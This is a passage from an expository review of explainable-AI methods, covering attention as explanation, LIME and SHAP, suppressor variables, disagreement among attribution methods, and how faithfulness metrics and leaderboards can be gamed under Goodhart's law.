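- They took the trained network's attention weights and fixed them in a simpler model that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes records this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
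- They trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, the copy's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

The attention weights from the copies were usually poor guides for the simpler model. On film reviews, it scored 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention is not arbitrary and does pick out useful words. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that attention is faithful, because the weights could help a second model without showing how the first one reached its output, just as highlighted commas could help users without describing the system's reasoning.

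How much the trained copies count against attention depends on the model assumption. If two networks that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, then attention gives two different explanations of the same reasoning, and at least one is wrong. But the copy may have learned to rely on different words than the original does. Its attention should then differ too, and the experiment would not be evidence against attention. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know how each network reached its output, which is what they had hoped to learn from attention.

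Both papers support more modest claims than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a high attention weight alone does not establish that a word was responsible for an output. They did not show that attention is always misleading, and they acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that Jain and Wallace's results should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in a set of attention weights, but said that people who only want a plausible explanation can still use them. Both papers concern recurrent networks. Current chatbots run on transformers, which apply attention repeatedly in successive layers, so neither result necessarily applies to them.

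The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. It is hard to settle partly because people have used the same words for different questions. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded from the poor results that attention is not an explanation. A faithful explanation could also fail that test, especially if it showed that the model deserved little trust.

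*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests that developers who want to know which words mattered to a prediction could set aside the dispute over attention and use feature-attribution methods, which are designed to answer that question. This is good advice only if the importance scores from those methods show what the model relied on.

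## Whether importance scores show what a model relied on

People usually take a high score from a feature-attribution method to mean that the model relied on that part of the input. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, change the input in many ways and record what happens to the output. Whether their high scores show what the model relied on depends on how they change the input.

### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

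Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain a single output of any model. To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME makes many copies of the text with some words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

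Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f is the complex model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which words the copy kept. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words in g. The importance scores are g's weights for the words.

In one example from Ribeiro and his co-authors, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The example shows LIME at its best because anyone can confirm the problem by counting words in the data. Ribeiro and his co-authors also acknowledged that a linear model may fit the classifier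 badly even close to the original input, and suggested reporting how well it fits.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its average output. SHAP starts with no known features, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the expected output. The change can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

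φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all feature sets S that exclude feature i. M is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that LIME produces the same scores if it uses a particular set of weights π and no penalty. The proof has given SHAP a reputation for rigour, but it applies only once someone has chosen v, and the three conditions do not determine which v to use.

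### What it means to remove a feature

A model that takes age and income as inputs usually cannot run on income alone. To find out what the model would do without the age, an explanation method has to replace the age with something else. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that simulate removing features in this way, and how they remove features is one of three choices that distinguish them.

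LIME deletes words from texts and greys out patches of images. For SHAP there are two common rules:

- Independent draws: fill in the missing features with values from randomly chosen records, whatever the known features are. The literature calls this the interventional rule.
- Conditioning: average over the values that the missing features tend to have when the known features are as they are. The literature calls this the observational or conditional rule.

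Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, then offered independent draws as a simplification for when features are unrelated. Real features are often related, so the definition and the usual calculation can give different scores.

Deleting words, greying out patches and drawing values independently all create off-distribution inputs, unlike any the model was trained on or meets in use. Independent draws might produce a six-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A model's output for such a record reveals little about how it treats real people. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, report this objection to "impossible data points" and also the objection that conditioning can credit features the model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included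 body mass index among the features to be scored, conditioning gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the others, although the model had never received it. Conditioning is also harder to compute because it requires estimating which values go together. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a continuing debate over when to use each rule.

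### A worked example

Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s mixed with interference d, and a second sensor picks up only the interference. The inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is s, so the model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts it exactly. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 1. The average output is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

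The first step is to work out v, the expected output, for each set of known inputs.

| Known inputs | v with independent draws | v with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Both | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Independent draws give the missing input an average of 0. Conditioning instead uses the known input to estimate the missing one. If x₁ = 3, the best guess for x₂ is 1.5, because signal and interference vary equally and so each accounts for half of the 3 on average. If x₂ = 2, the best guess for x₁ is 2, because the signal adds 0 on average.

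The second step is to add the inputs in both possible orders.

- Independent draws: if x₁ comes first, it contributes 3, and x₂ then contributes 1 − 3 = −2. If x₂ comes first, it contributes −2, and x₁ then contributes 1 − (−2) = 3. The Shapley values are 3 and −2.
- Conditioning: if x₁ comes first, it contributes 1.5, and x₂ then contributes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If x₂ comes first, it contributes 0, and x₁ then contributes 1. The averages are (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 for x₁ and (−0.5 + 0)/2 = −0.25 for x₂.

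Both pairs add up to 1, as they should, and neither contains a mistake. But x₂ looks two-thirds as important as x₁ under one rule and a fifth as important under the other. LIME would also give 3 and −2 if it removed an input by setting it to its average of 0 and applied no penalty.

Independent draws also create unrealistic inputs here. About one draw in 44 combines x₁ = 3 with an x₂ of −2 or less. That would require a signal of at least 5, which occurs in the real data about once in 3.5 million cases. These inputs do no harm in this example because f is the same subtraction for every input, but a neural network might give almost any output for them.

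### Explaining the model and explaining the world

On its own, x₂ contains no information about the target, because interference and signal are independent. The model uses it only to cancel the noise in x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is unusually high. A doctor who sees a large score for age could easily conclude that the disease depends on age.

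Haufe and his co-authors argue that most uses of importance scores assume that a feature with a non-zero score has a statistical association with the target. They call this the statistical association property and list popular methods that lack it, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. As part of the evidence, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods give in a problem with two features. Both versions of SHAP fail in the worked example too, since neither gives x₂ a score of zero. Benchmarks that delete high-scoring features would not reveal the problem, because deleting x₂ makes the model worse.

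One could reply that the score for x₂ accurately describes the model. If the second sensor broke and read 0, the output would rise from 1 to 3, which the score of −2 reflects. A score of zero would hide this dependence from an engineer who maintains the sensors. Chen and colleagues argue that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself and should use independent draws. Afroogh and colleagues, including Haufe, also note that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

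Even when the question is only about the model, "relied on" can mean several things. Changing x₂ in the data file while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but changing the actual interference does not, because both sensor readings shift together and the subtraction cancels the change. And since the output always equals s, knowing only x₂ doesn't help predict the output. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question the idea of a model "using" a feature.

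They apply the same point to a hiring model that gives some weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using sex to predict performance at work, or to remove differences between men and women from another feature, which would make its output less dependent on sex. A regulator would probably want to treat these cases differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the score alone. Replacing the model with a simpler one wouldn't help, because x₁ − x₂ is about as simple as a model can be.

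So the reply successfully defends the calculation. It doesn't justify the common practice of showing scores to a doctor and asking whether they make medical sense, because a correct model may need features that look irrelevant. How often this happens is uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that suppressors' effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

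Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the purpose. They tested this with a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent draws. This result was guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's score from independent draws equals the amount the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. In a more informative test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditioning recovered more of the 40 than independent draws did. Their advice is sensible, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

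Researchers can also design scores that ignore suppressors. For linear models, an earlier method, Pattern, measures how each input varies together with the model's output. In the worked example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to complex models. Its method fits a local linear model, as LIME does, and then measures how the inputs vary with that model's output. It gave fewer misleading scores than competing methods on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions. It needs access to the training data, with enough examples near the input being explained. It also wouldn't help the engineer with the broken sensor, because it measures something different from SHAP and so can't simply replace it.

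### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A suppressor at least affects what the model computes. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether scores might mostly follow whatever stands out in an image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the last it didn't appear at all.

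The networks in the first group learned to use the watermark. Their performance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue. Yet the watermark scored highly for all three groups, when it should have scored much higher for the first group if attribution methods showed what the networks had learned. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%.

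Some of these scores could still be true of the model. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when half the test images had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so it did affect them. But the scores barely help a developer tell whether a network has learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining a well-known success from 2019, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That network may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlighting is weak evidence of this if the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

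### Whether explanations need causal assumptions

An explanation may need to include how the inputs came about if a score's meaning can depend on it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose rises by 0.4 units for every unit of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 units if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient is diabetic, yet a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value for diabetes. The arithmetic is right, because a large breakfast is another explanation for a high glucose reading and so makes diabetes less likely. Someone who didn't know how the data arose might conclude that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

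A simple safeguard would be to check whether each feature alone correlates with the target. This would catch both breakfast and x₂ and requires no causal knowledge. Martin and Haufe object that it misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if the target is whether two coins match, neither coin alone helps predict it. Their own solution keeps the combinations but calculates what would happen if someone set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Breakfast then scores zero, and so would x₂ in the worked example, although the scores would no longer add up to the model's output.

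The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, and the result depends on it, so anyone who disputes the diagram can also dispute the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which describes an earlier method, shows that the scores for the same linear model change depending on whether one feature causes another or both share a common cause.

*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) makes the most general version of the argument. It divides the questions people ask of explainable AI into six, covering the data, the model's workings and individual decisions. A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes, together with the probabilities of outside influences. According to the paper's two theorems, anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions fully, while using a different one leads to at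 least one wrong answer.

The theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. It follows almost immediately that a wrong model must answer at least one question incorrectly. Karimi defends the result as an ideal to measure progress against, but concedes that the true causal model is rarely available and that data alone often cannot decide between several candidates. Karimi adds that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or possible biases.

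Karimi's argument is strongest for questions about the world, such as whether treating a symptom would help a patient. Questions about the model are different because its developers already have its complete causal structure, which is the program. They can change any input and run the program again, but they don't have a description of it that is short enough to read.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people apply several methods to the same output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another scored it as a reason not to.

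They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Their measures included the share of top features that two methods have in common and the share that also appear in the same position. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. Agreement was higher on less strict measures, but some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. On criminal-justice records with seven features, the team compared each method's top five, and any two sets of five out of seven must share at least three.

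For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP scored large patches and ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

Disagreement doesn't always mean that a method is wrong. In the worked example, the gradient gives 1 and −1, while gradient × input gives 3 and −2. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on tabular data. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The two pairs seem to measure different quantities, and users go wrong when they treat the scores as competing estimates of the same quantity.

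Users had little to help them choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), which tests plausibility. The headline finding, that 86% of respondents resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules or did not know how to, is based on only 14 people who had met such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two used a measure of quality.

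*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Agreement would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Developers may also have reasons to mislead. Slack and colleagues (2020, cited by Krishna and colleagues) showed that attributions can be made to hide a model's use of a feature.

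### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what someone can learn about a model from its importance scores alone. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

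Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. A test based on the scores has a sensitivity and a specificity, which are the rates at which it correctly recognises each of the two cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if the test has to work for every model in a flexible class,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same is true when the scores are used to judge whether the output responds to the feature at all.

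When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output at the input being explained minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's outputs far from that input can give the average any value without affecting how the model behaves near the input. Two models can therefore have different scores even if they are identical near the input, or the same score even if one rises there and the other falls.

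The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, that the class of models is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are, and that the user sees only the scores. Most importantly, its guarantee concerns the worst case. Networks trained on real data may rarely bend like this, in which case scores could be informative in practice.

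Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing. The image results may be too pessimistic, because the questions were about single pixels, which few users would ask about. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, since a person might well ask whether a higher income would improve a credit score.

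The theorem does not rule out several methods. In a linear model, dividing a SHAP score from independent draws by the feature's distance from its average gives the model's weight exactly. In the worked example, 3/3 = 1 and −2/2 = −1. Even here, the sign of the score alone does not show whether raising a feature would raise the output. If x₂ were −2, its score would be +2, although raising x₂ would still lower the output. For very small changes, the gradient correctly shows how the output would change.

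For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to check whether a 5% change in ten features could move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond this much, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is impractical. But a loan applicant who wants to know how the model would respond to one particular rise in income needs only one more run.

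## What happens when explanation scores become targets

Researchers also score explanations automatically by running models on altered inputs. If an explanation picks out the words that mattered to an output, deleting those words should change the output. ERASER, a 2019 benchmark for explanations of text models, includes two proxy scores based on this idea. Once researchers compare methods by these scores, developers have a reason to optimize for the scores themselves.

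### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both ERASER scores use the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label it predicted for the whole text. Let x be the text, ŷ the predicted label, ê the words that the explanation highlights, and x \ ê the text without those words. Hsia and colleagues define the scores as

comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x \ ê)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | ê) − f(ŷ | x).

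Comprehensiveness is high when the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is high when the model remains confident with only those words. ERASER defined sufficiency with the opposite sign, so lower was better. Hsia and colleagues reversed it so that higher is better for both metrics.

In their example, a model is 0.7 confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Its confidence falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If its confidence fell to 0 instead, comprehensiveness would be 0.7, the highest possible value for this review.

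The two scores can't add up to more than 1. When they are added, f(ŷ | x) cancels and leaves

f(ŷ | ê) − f(ŷ | x \ ê),

which is a difference between two probabilities. It equals 1 only if the model is certain of the label when it sees the highlighted words alone and gives the label no probability when it sees the rest. For the film review, comprehensiveness can reach 0.7 at most and sufficiency 0.3.

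Both formulas test the model on text with words missing, which is unlike the text it was trained on. A fall in confidence could mean that the deleted words mattered, or only that the model handles broken text badly. A developer could also game the scores, because broken text is easy to recognise.

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues wrapped a model in a second program containing a detector. The detector is a language model trained to recognise whether an input is a whole text, only the highlighted words, or a text without them. In the last two cases it also works out which label the model had predicted for the whole text. To create training examples, they ran the explanation method on each training text and cut the text accordingly. The wrapper then responds as follows:

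- Given a whole text, it passes the text to the original model and returns the usual output.
- Given only the highlighted words for some label, it reports a confidence of 1 in that label.
- Given a text without the highlighted words, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label and 1 in a different one.

Users submit whole texts, so they see the same predictions and explanations as before. Only the model's confidence on cut-up texts changes, and the scores depend on that confidence. The table shows the results for film reviews, with a tenth of each text highlighted.

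| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Sum of both scores | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 out of 100 in every case. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method did without it. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, which had more room to rise. The original model's confidence averaged 77.7% without the highlighted words, so it could fall much further, but it was already 85.8% with those words alone. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised LIME's total from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum.

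This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The scores give no information about how the wrapped model handles ordinary reviews, even if it counts as a different model that they describe correctly. Its confidence does collapse when the words disappear, but only on inputs that no user would submit. The trick also requires control of the model, so a researcher proposing a new highlighting method for someone else's fixed model could not use it. The danger is therefore greatest where competitors submit a model and its explanations together.

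### Explanations that encode the answer

When one part of a system selects words and another predicts a label from them, the selector can encode its own decision in the words it chooses, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, the selector picks a full stop when the answer is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor can then recover every answer, even though the punctuation doesn't explain any of them.

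Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X in 2021 to catch such codes. They train a separate evaluator to predict the correct labels from texts with random words masked. The evaluator never learns the selector's code, so a lone comma should be of very little use to it. To test a system, they give the evaluator only the selected words and compare its accuracy with the system's. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding.

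They then devised two codes that passed. The first highlights the words in the text most typical of the predicted label, judged by how often they appear in training texts with that label compared with other texts. On film reviews, where the system's accuracy was 92.5%, the evaluator reached 83.7% from ten such words and 92.4% from 100. With five words it reached only 77.6%, low enough to reveal the code.

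The second code searches the text for any single word that makes the evaluator output the predicted label. When the code has access to the evaluator, it matches the system's accuracy exactly. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. This version passed once it highlighted at least 50 words.

Neither code uses information about how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a model rated a review as positive because it recognised the reviewer's name. The first code might still highlight "wonderful" and "moving". Those words are evidence that the review is positive, so the evaluator can reasonably rely on them. Hsia and colleagues note that the designers of EVAL-X cared more about justifying the label than about explaining the model. The first code is less of a problem for that purpose, but a test that this code can pass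 does not measure faithfulness.

Searching for words that fool the evaluator is adversarial too. The first code also shows how the causal variant, in which raising the measure does nothing for the goal, could arise. A selector trained to score well on EVAL-X could learn to pick typical words without anyone intending to cheat.

### Ratings from people on a real leaderboard

Schuff and colleagues looked for Goodhart's law in an ordinary competition, the public HotpotQA leaderboard, where systems answer questions from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. The main score, joint F1, combines the accuracy of the answer with the overlap between the sentences the system selected and those human annotators marked. This overlap measures agreement with the annotators, not faithfulness. The researchers assumed that the explanations were faithful and asked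 whether the score matched what users thought of them.

They tested ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, which combined correct or random answers with correct, random or all available sentences. They recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States and assigned five to each system. Each worker saw 25 questions from a pool of 100, and rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them judge the answer, and whether it helped them understand how the system found it. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it took. The team also timed the workers.

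Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5. Earlier studies had found similarly weak correlations. In one that Schuff and colleagues cite, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at only 0.39 with people's ratings, while two kinds of human rating correlated at 0.82 with each other.

Two of the artificial systems had very different joint F1 scores but similar usability ratings. Both gave the correct answers. One showed only the annotators' sentences, about two per question, and had a perfect joint F1. The other showed every available sentence, about 41 per question, and scored 0.12. Users rated the usability of the first at 83.3 out of 100 and the second at 85.8, a difference that means little with five raters each.

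To see whether the score had become less valid with use, Schuff and colleagues calculated its correlation with the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moved the window forward in time. The correlations were moderately positive at first, then weakened and in some cases became negative. They concluded that Goodhart's law had affected the leaderboard.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The ten systems were submitted over about three years, so each window contains only a few. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.30 on whether explanations were useful and 0.42 on whether answers were correct, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Five of the ten systems had a joint F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. When scores are this close together, noise in the ratings can hide any real relationship, so the correlation could fall even if nobody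 had tuned a system to the score. The score also kept some value, since the real system with the highest joint F1 also had the highest usability rating.

If the decline is real, it could be an example of causal Goodhart. Early on, better systems may have produced explanations that matched the annotators more closely and were also more useful. Later developers could have improved the match without helping users. The decline could also be an example of extremal Goodhart, if tuning pushed later systems beyond the range where the score tracked usefulness. Ten systems are too few to distinguish between these two possibilities.

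### How the choice of baseline changes the winner

Image researchers commonly use two scores called Deletion and Insertion. For Deletion, they replace an image's pixels from most to least important and measure how quickly the model's output falls. For Insertion, they start with none of the original pixels, restore them in the same order, and measure how quickly the output rises. Both scores need a baseline, which is whatever replaces a missing pixel, such as black, grey or random noise.

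The choice of baseline, the value that replaces a removed pixel, can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a model computes 4x₁ + x₂ from two pixels with brightness x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.9. Replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the output by 1.2, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so an explanation that ranks the first pixel higher scores higher. If the baseline is dark grey (0.2) instead, the same model and image give drops of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.7, so the opposite ranking scores higher.

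In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with real explanation methods. They computed Deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using 11 baselines, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline. They also proved that the best method can change with the baseline even for linear models. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are among the best methods when the test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best when it adds uniform random noise.

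Insertion gave more stable rankings, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of its score came from images far outside what the model normally sees. The test begins with an image made entirely of baseline pixels, so the score may mostly reflect how quickly a method gets the model back to familiar images. Most of the Deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images.

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removes information without making the image too strange, but existing baselines achieved one goal at the expense of the other. Software that fills gaps realistically doesn't solve this. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software may replace that snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in place. The researchers instead generated an image for each model that reduces the signals entering its final layer to nearly zero. This improved the trade-off,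 although the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best image, and each model needs its own baseline.

Dependence on a baseline becomes an example of Goodhart's law when researchers try several baselines and report the one that favours their method. This would be the regressional variant, since part of the winning score would come from a lucky match between method and baseline. The dependence alone is not an example, because it exists before anyone competes for a high score.

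### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Scores can also disagree because they test different claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity each rank a different explanation highest. Infidelity measures how far the changes in output differ from those the importance scores predict, so a lower value is better.

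In their example, rescaled here so that the model's confidence starts at 1, an input has four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these four numbers and an explanation's scores. For the other two measures, the explanation highlights its two highest-scoring features.

| Explanation's scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
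|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | −0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **−0.65** | 0.75 |
| C: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | −0.70 | **0.95** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model's confidence is only 0.05 when it is given just A's top two features. Explanation C gives those two features low scores, yet removing C's own top two does the most damage because it leaves only that weak pair. The differences come from how the features work together, which no list of four separate scores can fully describe.

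Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts don't show that two of the measures are faulty. A set of highlighted words could mean that those words were necessary for the model's output or that they would have been sufficient for it, and requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't specify which. Researchers therefore have to decide what an explanation means before they can measure whether it is true, and they should base that decision on how the explanation will be used.

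They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a loan refusal letter. The procedure uses a Shapley calculation to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the applicant's features, then reports the features with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

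Ranking problems by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss problems that matter. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no importance to either. A lender therefore can't avoid the choice by switching to a simpler measure.

This disagreement, like the choice of baseline, is a problem with the premise that a high score means a good explanation, and it arises even without competition. But a developer who is free to choose the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the method a high score, and then Goodhart's law also applies.

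### Searching for a model with a convenient explanation

An analyst can also keep the same explanation method and change the model. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data while relying on different features. Someone who wants to say that a feature doesn't matter can search among them for a model in which that feature has low SHAP scores. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only those with a significant result.

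Sharma and colleagues tested this on 23 public datasets. They trained a standard model on each and noted its most important feature. Then they spent an hour running software that automatically tries different models and settings, looking for a more accurate model in which that feature was no longer among the top three. They found no such model for about a third of the datasets, but for about another third, the feature fell outside the top three in almost every more accurate model.

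They next wrote a search for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP score. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. It took 7 seconds on diabetes data and 55 minutes on credit data. A longer search covered the four most important features of every dataset and found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 features.

A feature is easy to hide when others contain the same information, because a model can rely on those instead. Sharma and colleagues argue that if all the features were independent, nobody could manipulate the scores without losing accuracy.

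SHAP scores may correctly describe a model chosen through X-hacking, but it is a mistake to treat that model's explanation as a fact about the data. On cardiac data, for example, an analyst could pick a model in which height appears to lower the risk of disease and omit equally good models in which it doesn't. In the datasets where nearly every better model dropped the feature, however, the standard model's explanation was the unusual one, and replacing it might be an improvement.

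A deliberate search of this kind is an adversarial case of Goodhart's law. An honest analyst could produce a milder, regressional version by trying several models and stopping when the explanation looks sensible. To detect either, Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers run their own automatic search and see where the reported SHAP score falls among those of comparable models. An extreme value would be suspicious, but only if the search covered the models a reasonable analyst might have used. Preregistering the models and settings would also help.

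### Deliberate demonstrations and ordinary research

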